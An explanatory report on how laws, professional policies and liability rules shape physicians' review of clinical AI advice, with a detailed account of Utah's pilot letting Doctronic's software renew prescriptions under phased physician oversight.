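Illinois took a stricter approach to mental health in August 2025, with a law that prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or communicating with clients as a therapist would. A licensed professional may use AI for administrative and supplementary work, but must review and approve any treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation the AI generates. The law is clear about who decides and when, but sets no standard for how thorough the review must be. California's legislature passed a comparable bill, SB 903, in 2026. According to Holland & Knight, Governor Newsom vetoed it because he thought its broad definitions would harm legitimate clinical tools not intended to replace psychotherapy.

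Professional and international bodies have more room to describe good practice because their policies are not binding. The American Medical Association's 2024 principles call for a qualified person to intervene at specified points in decisions influenced by AI, and for physicians to apply their judgment earlier when the potential harm to the patient is greater. Potential harm is a useful test of whether a physician must approve a decision before it takes effect. For example, a physician could check reminders for routine blood tests after they are sent, but should approve a full dose of anticoagulant before it is given.

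The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance says that people should remain in control of medical decisions and that their oversight should be meaningful. It suggests deciding case by case whether to use AI at all and designing systems that rank several options instead of giving a single answer. Ranked options at least make the alternatives visible.

Some states also regulate the software that insurers use. Under a 2024 California law, a licensed professional rather than a health plan's software must decide whether care is medically necessary, according to BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024). Utah's SB 319 requires professionals to base such determinations on their own medical judgment rather than on AI recommendations, according to *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*, a blog post by the email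 security company Paubox. These laws matter for decision authority because a patient may be unable to afford the treatment that they and their doctor choose if the insurer refuses to pay. However, a reviewer with a long queue of claims has the same reasons as a busy doctor to accept the software's output.

### Sixty approvals in an hour

These rules can be compared by applying each to a physician who approves 60 AI treatment recommendations in an hour and overrides none. The answers below are interpretations, since no court has ruled on such a case under these provisions.

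| Rule | What it requires | Does the physician's hour comply? |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1979, March draft | No AI for activities that need professional judgment | No. The hospital could not use the system for this at any speed |
| AB 1979, draft of 23 April | No decision rests solely on the output, and a professional exercises independent judgment when approving it | Only if she actually assessed each case |
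| AB 1979, as signed | Reasonable steps so that a professional retains the ability to judge independently | Probably, if she chose the pace. If the hospital imposed it, the hospital may be in breach |
| AB 2575, vetoed | No retaliation solely for overriding or relying on an output | Yes. It set no standard for review |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A system that people can understand, override and stop, and overseers with training, authority and support | The design may comply. The hospital may not, if she lacks support |
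| FDA guidance | Software that lets professionals review the basis for its recommendations | Her pace is not the test, but software intended for such rapid approval might not qualify for the exemption |
| Illinois therapy law (for a therapist approving treatment plans) | A licensed professional reviews and approves AI-generated plans | Yes, if a minute's reading counts as review |
| AMA and WHO policy | Specified points of human intervention and meaningful oversight | Doubtful, but neither policy is binding |
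| California's insurance law (for a physician reviewing claims) | A licensed professional decides whether care is medically necessary | In form, yes |

Only the March draft clearly bans careless approval, but it also bans useful advice. The draft of 23 April comes closest to requiring real review, but an inspector would find it hard to prove a violation. A one-minute approval might come from a physician who had read all 60 records the evening before, or from one who looked at the screen while thinking about something else.

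Requiring each hospital to measure how long a careful review takes for each type of decision, and to provide enough staff for it, would be better than writing a minimum time into law. A legal minimum would not solve the problem, because a minute may be enough to renew a stable patient's blood pressure tablets but not to weigh a clot against an earlier bleed, and physicians could leave the screen open until the time had passed. If a decision to start an anticoagulant takes six minutes to review, 60 such recommendations need six hours of a physician's time. A hospital that pays for only one hour has in effect decided that most of those patients will receive whatever the system recommends.

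### A workflow for starting an anticoagulant

Dr Parker's hospital could turn the seven points into a routine for stable patients with a small pulmonary embolism. If a patient is deteriorating, the physician should treat first and complete the record later.

1. **Record the patient's priorities.** Before anyone opens PE-TER's recommendation, the physician asks what the patient fears most and how they compare a serious bleed with a serious clot. She writes the answer in the patient's own words, in a field that will appear beside the recommendation. She also asks about earlier bleeds and medicines bought without a prescription, and corrects any misunderstanding about the risks.
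2. **Commit to a view.** The physician enters a provisional plan, a rough estimate of the bleeding risk and her main reason. PE-TER displays its output only after she has done so.
3. **Show the basis of the advice.** The screen gives separate estimates for clots and bleeds, lists the facts that PE-TER used, and marks anything missing. It warns her if developers had little data on patients with both kidney disease and a previous bleed. It also shows the alternatives, including monitoring without a drug.
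4. **Examine any disagreement.** If the two plans differ, she checks whether the cause is missing information, a different estimate of risk or a different view of how much each outcome matters. She can call a named senior colleague if the facts remain unclear and there is time.
5. **Ask the patient.** She explains the options and her own recommendation, and mentions PE-TER's advice if it differs. The patient accepts or refuses.
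6. **Sign one order.** Nobody can approve these orders in batches. Accepting and overriding the recommendation take the same number of clicks and need the same one-line reason. A nurse who notices new bleeding can hold the next dose and call the physician.

The software should log the version of PE-TER, the data it received, its output, the physician's initial opinion, the final order, her reason and the patient's choice. An auditor can then see whether she changed her mind after reading the advice, which a signature alone would not show. The log should also mark overrides that followed a patient's refusal, so auditors can count them separately.

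Asking physicians to commit to a view before they see the AI's advice may reduce the average benefit of that advice, but it is reasonable here because a wrong dose can cause a fatal bleed and the patient is stable enough to wait a few minutes. The hospital should test this approach on past cases with known answers by showing some physicians PE-TER's output from the start.

### Who should audit the overrides?

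A small audit committee could include a specialist in blood clotting, a pharmacist, an emergency physician and a patient representative. It should exclude the physicians' line managers, who may want faster work, and PE-TER's developer, which has an interest in seeing the system's advice accepted. Each quarter the committee would review a random sample of overrides, accepted recommendations and cases where the physician and PE-TER agreed from the start. Reviewers should judge each case without knowing which recommendation was the physician's and which was PE-TER's. They should consider the information available at the time as well as the outcome, since a patient can bleed after a good decision.

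The committee should not set a target for the override rate, because physicians with the same rate can perform very differently. Suppose two physicians each receive 200 recommendations, of which 180 are right, and each overrides 20 (10%). Accepting every recommendation would result in 180 correct decisions. The first physician overrides 4 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones. If she chooses the right treatment whenever she overrides a wrong recommendation, she makes 192 correct decisions (180 − 4 + 16). The second overrides 18 right recommendations and 2 wrong ones and, on the same assumption, makes 164 correct decisions (180 − 18 + 2).

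One physician may not see enough cases for even this comparison. If a physician receives 100 recommendations a year and 10 are wrong, catching 4 of the 10 gives an estimated catch rate of 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 70%. The committee should therefore combine results across physicians to judge the workflow, and give each physician their own results privately as feedback.

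Physicians may rarely override PE-TER because it is accurate, because they are rushed, or because they fear criticism. The committee can compare override rates between quiet and busy shifts, and check how often physicians abandon a correct first view after seeing wrong advice. If overrides nearly disappear on busy nights while PE-TER's errors do not, the hospital should add staff or stop using PE-TER at those times.

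The hospital should keep these reviews separate from discipline. A physician who expects every recorded doubt to count against her will soon enter provisional plans that match what PE-TER usually recommends. If the committee finds care that may have been dangerous, it can refer the case to the hospital's ordinary process for poor care. That process should apply the same standard whether the physician followed PE-TER or overrode it.

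## Does legal liability push doctors to follow the system or to overrule it?

The log that Dr Parker's hospital keeps for its auditors could also become evidence in a lawsuit. If her patient comes to harm, lawyers can see whether she followed PE-TER or overrode it, and she may think about this when she signs the order.

Malpractice claims usually depend on fault. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in both the United States and Germany, a patient must generally prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. A doctor who met the standard of care should not be liable for a bad outcome, even if another treatment would have worked better.

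### Four cases, two of them harmful

Suppose that a system's advice is "right" if following it would have avoided the harm and "wrong" if following it caused the harm.

| | The system was right | The system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor follows it** | No harm from the choice, so normally no claim | Harm. The doctor is liable if a reasonably careful doctor would have rejected the advice |
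| **The doctor rejects it** | Harm. The doctor is liable if a reasonably careful doctor would have given the recommended treatment | No harm from the choice, so normally no claim |

Lawsuits arise when a doctor follows the system's wrong advice or rejects its correct advice. A doctor who catches the system's error gets no legal credit, because the patient has no injury to sue over.

The table covers only the choice of treatment. A doctor who follows good advice can still be liable for not telling the patient about an important risk, as the hospital was in the eyelid case.

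The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that standard care is the legally safe choice, because courts have traditionally compared a doctor's treatment with normal practice. A doctor who follows unusual advice from an AI system risks liability if the patient is harmed. If she rejects the advice and gives the usual treatment, she can defend herself by pointing to normal practice, even if the system was right.

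This could change once using the system becomes part of the standard of care. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports that most legal experts still hold the clinician responsible for the final decision. It also describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using a highly accurate or widely adopted tool that would have prevented an error.

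A duty to consult a system is different from a duty to obey it. If PE-TER became standard, a doctor who never opened it might breach the duty to consult. Dr Parker would not, because she read the advice and had reasons to prefer monitoring. But if the advice was right, rejecting it would become harder to defend, since she would have to explain why she departed from a source her colleagues normally follow. Following wrong advice would become easier to defend, unless she had missed something obvious, such as the earlier bleed.

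### Mock jurors and the chemotherapy dose

In American trials, lay jurors commonly decide whether a doctor's care was reasonable. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how jurors might judge a doctor's response to AI advice. The 1,356 participants included in the analysis each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. A system in routine use recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

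Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts routinely appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether a doctor breached the standard of care.

| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
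| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' rating for an accepted nonstandard dose as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the system's advice to give the standard dose and gave a nonstandard one. When the system recommended the nonstandard dose, rejecting it gave the doctor no clear advantage, contrary to Price and colleagues' prediction. In 2020, participants rated acceptance slightly higher. Tobia and colleagues conclude that malpractice law may encourage doctors to follow AI advice.

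The evidence that doctors are free to accept or reject nonstandard advice is weaker. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the ratings for accepting and rejecting it as equivalent, but their test allows any difference below half a standard deviation. Among the American adults, that is about 0.8 points, so the test could have counted a difference as large as the study's main finding, the 0.71 points between accepting and rejecting standard advice, as equivalent.

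Tacconelli and colleagues also think the German physicians, like the other groups, gave weight both to standard care and to the system's advice. But the physicians rated acceptance of either dose about equally, and the effect of rejecting advice did not differ significantly between the doses. Their answers fit a simpler rule about as well, that following the system is more reasonable than rejecting it. With only 248 physicians, the study cannot firmly separate the two explanations.

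Participants also gave ratings rather than verdicts, and they did not hear competing experts or deliberate with other jurors. All but one of the average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so participants mostly leaned towards finding the doctor reasonable. They all read about the same cancer treatment.

### Radiologists who miss what the system found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 adults judged hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other a missed abnormality in the chest delayed treatment and the patient died. Participants learned either that no AI was involved or that an AI system had found or missed the problem. Some also learned the system's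 error rate.

The radiologist missed the brain bleed in every version of the case. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the system had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the system had found it. Bernstein calls the increase when the system had found the bleed an "AI penalty".

Information about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from a half to a third once participants knew the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI is always right.

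Error rates matter because jurors see an unrepresentative sample of a radiologist's work. Suppose a system raises 100 alarms, of which 90 are false. A radiologist correctly dismisses 88 of the false alarms, orders further scans for the other two, and confirms nine of the ten real bleeds. The lawsuit will be about the bleed she missed. Unless someone tells the jurors about the 88 patients she spared an unnecessary scan, they may conclude that she should have trusted the system.

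A follow-up published in March 2026 varied whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI result. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that she had breached the duty of care if she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI result, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. Committing to a view first, as Dr Parker does in her hospital's workflow, may therefore protect a doctor in court as well as help her judge independently. But the experiment measured how careful the radiologist appeared, not whether a second reading finds more bleeds, and reading twice takes more time.

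Grayson Baird, a co-author, argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests as a result. The incentive is stronger when the AI flags a problem than when it finds none. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm orders an unnecessary scan, which is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed bleed. If the AI flags nothing but she suspects a bleed, ordering the scan is again legally safer. Liability in imaging therefore favours further testing whenever either the radiologist suspects a problem or the AI flags one, so the likely result is more testing rather than general deference to the AI.

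### When legal safety and the patient's interest differ

Doctors worry about liability both for following an AI system and for overruling it. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) were concerned that relying on AI without thinking critically could be negligent. One also worried about the legal effect of recording whether they had accepted or rejected its advice. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatry study, physicians feared legal trouble if their own assessment differed from the system's. Physicians in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) were unsure how an AI recommendation would count in a malpractice case, and almost all wanted to keep consulting colleagues even when they agreed with the tool.

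A doctor's legal interest can conflict with her patient's medical interest if rejecting right advice and following wrong advice carry different liability. Suppose Dr Parker thinks there is a 60% chance that PE-TER is wrong, and that either mistake would harm the patient equally. She should override it. But if rejecting right advice would expose her to three times as much liability as following wrong advice, her expected liability is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units if she overrides PE-TER and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units if she follows it. A doctor concerned only with her legal risk would follow PE-TER until she was more than 75% sure that it was wrong, so between 50% and 75%, liability would push her towards the treatment she thought was worse for the patient.

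The ratio of three is invented. Higher liability does not always push doctors in the same direction. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents an economic model in which physicians may use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they fear being sued. When liability is high, the developer has more reason to make its system accurate, and physicians may then rely on it too much. These results are theoretical, not observations of what doctors do.

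Court decisions offer little guidance so far. Tacconelli and colleagues say there are too few real negligence cases about medical AI to study. According to Penn State, most malpractice cases settle outside the public record, and those that reach court take years.

### Blame without control

The technology researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator similarly protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

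Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, show how this could happen in a clinic that buys a system research has found to be faster and more accurate than humans. Doctors now only check the system's outputs instead of assessing patients fully. Because checking takes less time, the clinic gives each doctor more patients, and soon the doctors have time only to approve the outputs. If the system makes a mistake, the doctor who signed may bear more of the liability than her part in the decision warrants, which shields the developer and the hospital that designed the workflow.

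Giorgetti and colleagues also argue that doctors should not bear all the liability because the system is a co-decision maker, but their example supports sharing liability even if the system is not one. The clinic chose the workload and the developer built the system, so each could have prevented the error more easily than the doctor.

However, a named person should remain responsible for good reasons. An injured patient deserves an explanation from someone who knew the case, and software cannot be held accountable. If the developer, hospital and doctor can each blame the others, the patient may get no explanation. A doctor who expects to answer for a decision also has more reason to check it.

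These reasons support having a doctor who must explain the decision, but they do not show that she should always take the blame or pay the damages. She could explain what happened while the hospital compensates the patient. A patient also gains little from a named doctor whose only explanation is that she had a minute for each case and the system is usually right.

### The liability clause in AB 2575

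California's legislature tried to stop companies from shifting all the blame to clinicians. From its March draft onward, AB 2575 barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a system from arguing that a health worker's failure to override it was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the injury. Suppose PE-TER fails to account for an earlier bleed, Dr Parker follows its advice and the patient bleeds again. Under the bill, the developer could not have escaped liability by arguing that Dr Parker should have stopped the error.

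In March, the clause covered AI generally as well as decision support systems (Assembly Committee on Health, 2026). By April, legislators had narrowed it to clinical decision support systems (California Assembly, 2026). The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, kept the clause but added more exceptions. Defendants could show that they had taken reasonable precautions, such as clearly warning hospitals about a system's limits. The clause also did not apply to malpractice suits against licensed staff who provide direct care.

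From the start, the bill let defendants present evidence that someone else was partly at fault, so a jury could still have put 60% of the blame on Dr Parker and 40% on the developer. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* slightly overstates the bill's effect when it describes it as a protection against scapegoating health workers, because the bill would have prevented only a complete transfer of blame.

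The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) states that clinicians "retain full oversight and responsibility". It also criticises the bill's liability provisions, but its specific complaint is that employers would face liability for disciplining staff, which those provisions did not cover.

Governor Newsom vetoed the whole bill. Both reasons reported by Holland & Knight concern its protection against retaliation, so legislators could reintroduce the liability clause separately without raising either objection. California law already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but because of the veto they can still argue that a clinician should have overridden it. AB 1979 could even help a hospital make that argument, because a doctor who could still judge independently had a chance to catch the error.

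### Who else could bear the liability?

Developers may be able to leave liability with doctors through the American learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug manufacturer can generally meet its duty to warn patients by warning the prescriber. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the doctrine works differently when AI supports a clinician than when it advises patients directly. If courts applied the doctrine to PE-TER, a warning about the system's weak data on kidney disease could help the developer and leave Dr Parker more exposed to liability.

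Etkin and Joralemon also think malpractice law may require clinicians to ask whether patients have taken prescribing advice from a chatbot. They cite a test in which ChatGPT found no interaction between the COVID-19 treatment Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, although the combination is dangerous.

Moving liability away from doctors does not necessarily make them freer to disagree. It depends on which mistakes the new rule covers.

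| Who pays | After following wrong advice | After rejecting right advice | Likely effect on the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, for its system's errors | Developer | Doctor | Stronger pressure to follow |
| The hospital, for both mistakes | Hospital | Hospital | Less fear of lawsuits, but possible pressure from the employer |
| A shared fund, without proof of fault | Fund | Fund | Little legal pressure either way, unless the fund reclaims money from doctors |

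Making only the developer liable would give it a good reason to improve its system, but could leave doctors with no legal reason to question the system's advice. In the PE-TER example, Dr Parker's expected liability for following the advice would fall from 0.6 to zero, while her expected liability for overriding it would stay at 1.2.

Hospital liability avoids this problem and puts the cost on the organisation that sets the workload. A hospital that has to pay for harm caused by rushed approvals has a reason to hire more staff. But it might also decide that the cheapest protection is to make doctors follow the system, so this approach needs a rule against punishing doctors for careful overrides. The hospital should also be able to recover money from a developer whose defective system caused the harm.

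Hospitals and developers could pay into a shared fund that compensates patients without a long argument over whose mistake it was. This would leave doctors the most freedom to use their judgment, but give hospitals and developers less reason to prevent errors unless those with worse records paid more. Patients would still need some way to find out what went wrong.

Zhang proposes linking liability to how much of the decision a system makes. This would be fairer than treating every doctor as equally in control, but courts could not tell from a system's "advisory" label how much control a doctor had. They would need to look at the time and information the doctor had. A log like the one in Dr Parker's workflow could help them establish this.

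## When may a system decide without a doctor?

In the cases so far, a doctor signs the final order. Utah is testing whether software can renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving them first. The company Doctronic runs the system, and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy supervises it. The state has published the contract, the drug list and some early results, so outsiders can check what evidence it requires before it lets software decide alone.

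### What Utah agreed to

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The parties signed it in October 2025, and the state announced it in January 2026. Utah law lets the office temporarily relax particular state rules so a company can test a product. Here the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months when Doctronic's system renews a prescription within the agreed limits.

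The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries, including blood pressure tablets, inhalers, contraceptives, antidepressants and the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban. The list left out controlled substances (drugs with extra legal restrictions because people may misuse them), injections and short courses of antibiotics.

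A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photo with dispensing records held by Surescripts and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient then answers the software's questions about why they take the drug, whether it works, and any side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms or recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system recommends renewal; otherwise, a doctor decides.

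The contract reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | When a doctor reviews the renewals |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before each one goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | After each one has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | Everyone after that | Afterwards, in a monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

Doctronic's system becomes autonomous only in phase two, and even then a pharmacist has to dispense the drug. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

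The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later made phase one stricter. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 renewals of its own before moving to phase two, and the office must approve the move. This is an improvement, because 250 patients spread across 192 drugs would average only 1.3 per drug. The office also removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets.

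### Did early reports get it wrong?

Early coverage of Utah's AI prescription renewal pilot suggested that no doctor was involved. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described renewals "without physician involvement", and Ghosh and Godfrey (2026), in *Utah's AI Prescription Renewal Pilot Could Inform Policy*, wrote that the system worked without doctors' direct involvement. The state had encouraged this impression by describing the system as autonomous in its press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026).

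These accounts describe the programme's aim, but in phase one a licensed physician had to approve every renewal. Becker's mentioned a review of early prescriptions later in its report, and Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that humans would oversee the first renewals.

The programme was still in phase one about seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. On that evidence, Doctronic's system had not renewed a prescription on its own authority by then. The original 12 months ended in October 2026, and the office must make a new decision to extend the programme.

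### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. It passed the other 28% to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. For every 100 requests, this gives:

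| The system's action | The physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 65.5 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information first | 6.5 |
| Passed the case to a physician | Agreed that this was appropriate | 19.3 |
| Passed the case to a physician | Thought it overly cautious | 8.7 |

The 6.5 requests (72 × 0.09) matter most for the later phases. In these cases, the physician had not necessarily decided that the drug was wrong, but wanted something else first, such as a laboratory result. In phase two, the patient could already be taking the renewed drug by the time the physician made the request.

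A second physician reviewed these disputed cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of recommended renewals, which leaves about 2 of every 100 requests in which neither did. Counting a renewal as appropriate when either physician approves can only raise the agreement rate. A fairer check would also have a second physician review some of the renewals that the first had approved, and count the objections.

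Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This could mean that the system judges as well as a physician, or that physicians are inconsistent about renewals. The physicians who reviewed the system's decisions worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

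### Agreement and patient outcomes

These agreement rates count shared mistakes as successes. The physicians judged each case from the information the system had gathered, so if that information didn't show that a patient's kidneys had deteriorated, they could approve the same harmful renewal. Automation bias could raise agreement further if the physicians saw the system's recommendation before forming a view.

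Agreement rates also don't show what happened to patients afterwards. The state would need to know whether they took their medicine, kept their blood pressure under control or needed hospital treatment, and compare them with similar patients who renewed through a clinic. About three months into the programme, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. It had planned most outcome measures for later phases.

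On the same page, the office reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as moderate at most. An outside security review found weaknesses that someone might exploit deliberately, though the office thought harm to typical users was unlikely. The lack of reported incidents is reassuring about common harms but not about rare ones. If 250 patients renewed a prescription and none came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 1.2%, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the figure would fall to about 0.24%.

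Doctronic's pre-launch evidence had similar limits. In a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis did so in only 81%. The study again measured agreement with clinicians, and it covered urgent care, which differs from renewing a drug that a patient has taken for years.

### The medical board's objection

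In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that renewing a prescription involves checking the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without these checks patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

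The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials said physicians were reviewing every renewal, medical specialists had examined the plan before launch, and the state could cancel the programme if it proved unsafe. They invited the board to examine the data, and the office later set up a joint working group with the board. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, Doctronic's founders argued that "the status quo is the biggest risk", because patients already go without medicine when they can't get a timely renewal.

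Physician review addresses the board's objection only in phase one. The board was worried about renewals that no clinician has assessed, and the later phases would allow them. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, while phase one was still under way, to press for continued physician oversight.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) examines the limits of dispensing records more closely. These records show which drugs a patient has collected, but not a recent kidney test, a new pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The office acknowledged that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for. But it decided not to require access to health records or a telehealth appointment, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a strict rule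 could exclude many of them. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free appointment, and document why any patients decline.

The office argued that ordinary renewals often rely on no more information than this. It noted that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and that clinicians in busy practices approve many requests from a queue with little individual review. The comparison with busy practices is fair and suggests that a doctor's approval can be a formality. The comparison with pharmacists is weaker, because an emergency refill covers a gap until the patient can reach the prescriber, whereas Doctronic's renewal replaces the prescriber's decision. The office also cited physician review in phase one as a reason not to require health records. That reason no longer applies in phase two,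 so the office should reconsider whether to require them before it allows any group of drugs to move to that phase.

### Accountability and scope creep

TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, raised the same question in a personal capacity.

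Doctronic's terms of service were worrying because they ruled out liability for malpractice and capped damages at six months of fees or $200, whichever was more. In its May memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

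Every renewal also carries a licensed physician's name, which gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible, but in phase three that physician may never have seen the request. Under the contract, the state will not take licensing action against a physician who was only the named prescriber for a renewal. The office maintains that licensing standards for physicians are unchanged. The written standards are unchanged, but the state has agreed not to enforce some of them here. The patient can still sue, so unless the company pays, the named physician could become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

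Mello also warned of scope creep, in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that physicians have judged some referrals overly cautious. His co-founder, Matt Pavelle, hopes to add some injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. Either change could help patients, but the 91% agreement rate was measured before tuning. A version that refers fewer cases should return to prior review for the kinds of case it newly approves.

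### Should states license AI systems?

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI tools that work increasingly like clinicians need a licensing framework, with common standards for when they are ready to practise. Utah officials have proposed a similar idea to the medical board. The FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor the system through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would continue to enforce standards afterwards. The Doctronic programme's three phases already look like a short residency.

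The analogy with junior doctors is helpful but incomplete. Software that misapplies a guideline could repeat the mistake for every similar patient in the state, whereas a doctor who misunderstands it endangers only her own patients. An update can also change how software behaves overnight. A licence for software should therefore cover one version and one task, and require new tests after any major change. It would also need to state who pays when the system causes harm.

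### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has extended the approach to other companies. In March 2026 it allowed Legion Health's chatbot to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce required more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's contract makes agreement a benchmark but sets no figure. If both companies measure agreement in the same way, neither Doctronic's 91% nor the 97% it reached with second opinions would meet Utah's standard for Legion.

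Three more companies joined in October (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise and care plans for women, and Nolla Health will issue first prescriptions for acne. Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

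Nolla's software diagnoses as well as prescribes. It assesses the patient's clinical information and photographs of their face, then chooses from a fixed set of topical treatments. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, they review prescriptions after patients receive them, and later they check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the reviews as daily and the later samples as weekly, but the office describes weekly reviews and monthly samples of at least 10%. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that, to advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the cases that the software must never approve.

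Software that writes a first prescription does more of a doctor's work than software that renews one, but a first prescription is not always riskier. An unsuitable acne cream will usually do less harm than renewing an anticoagulant for someone who has started to bleed.

California has moved in the opposite direction from Utah by banning AI from performing licensed functions independently. Utah can relax only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software might be a medical device that needs FDA review, and asked whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe at all. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). For now, patients there depend mainly on the state's own checks.

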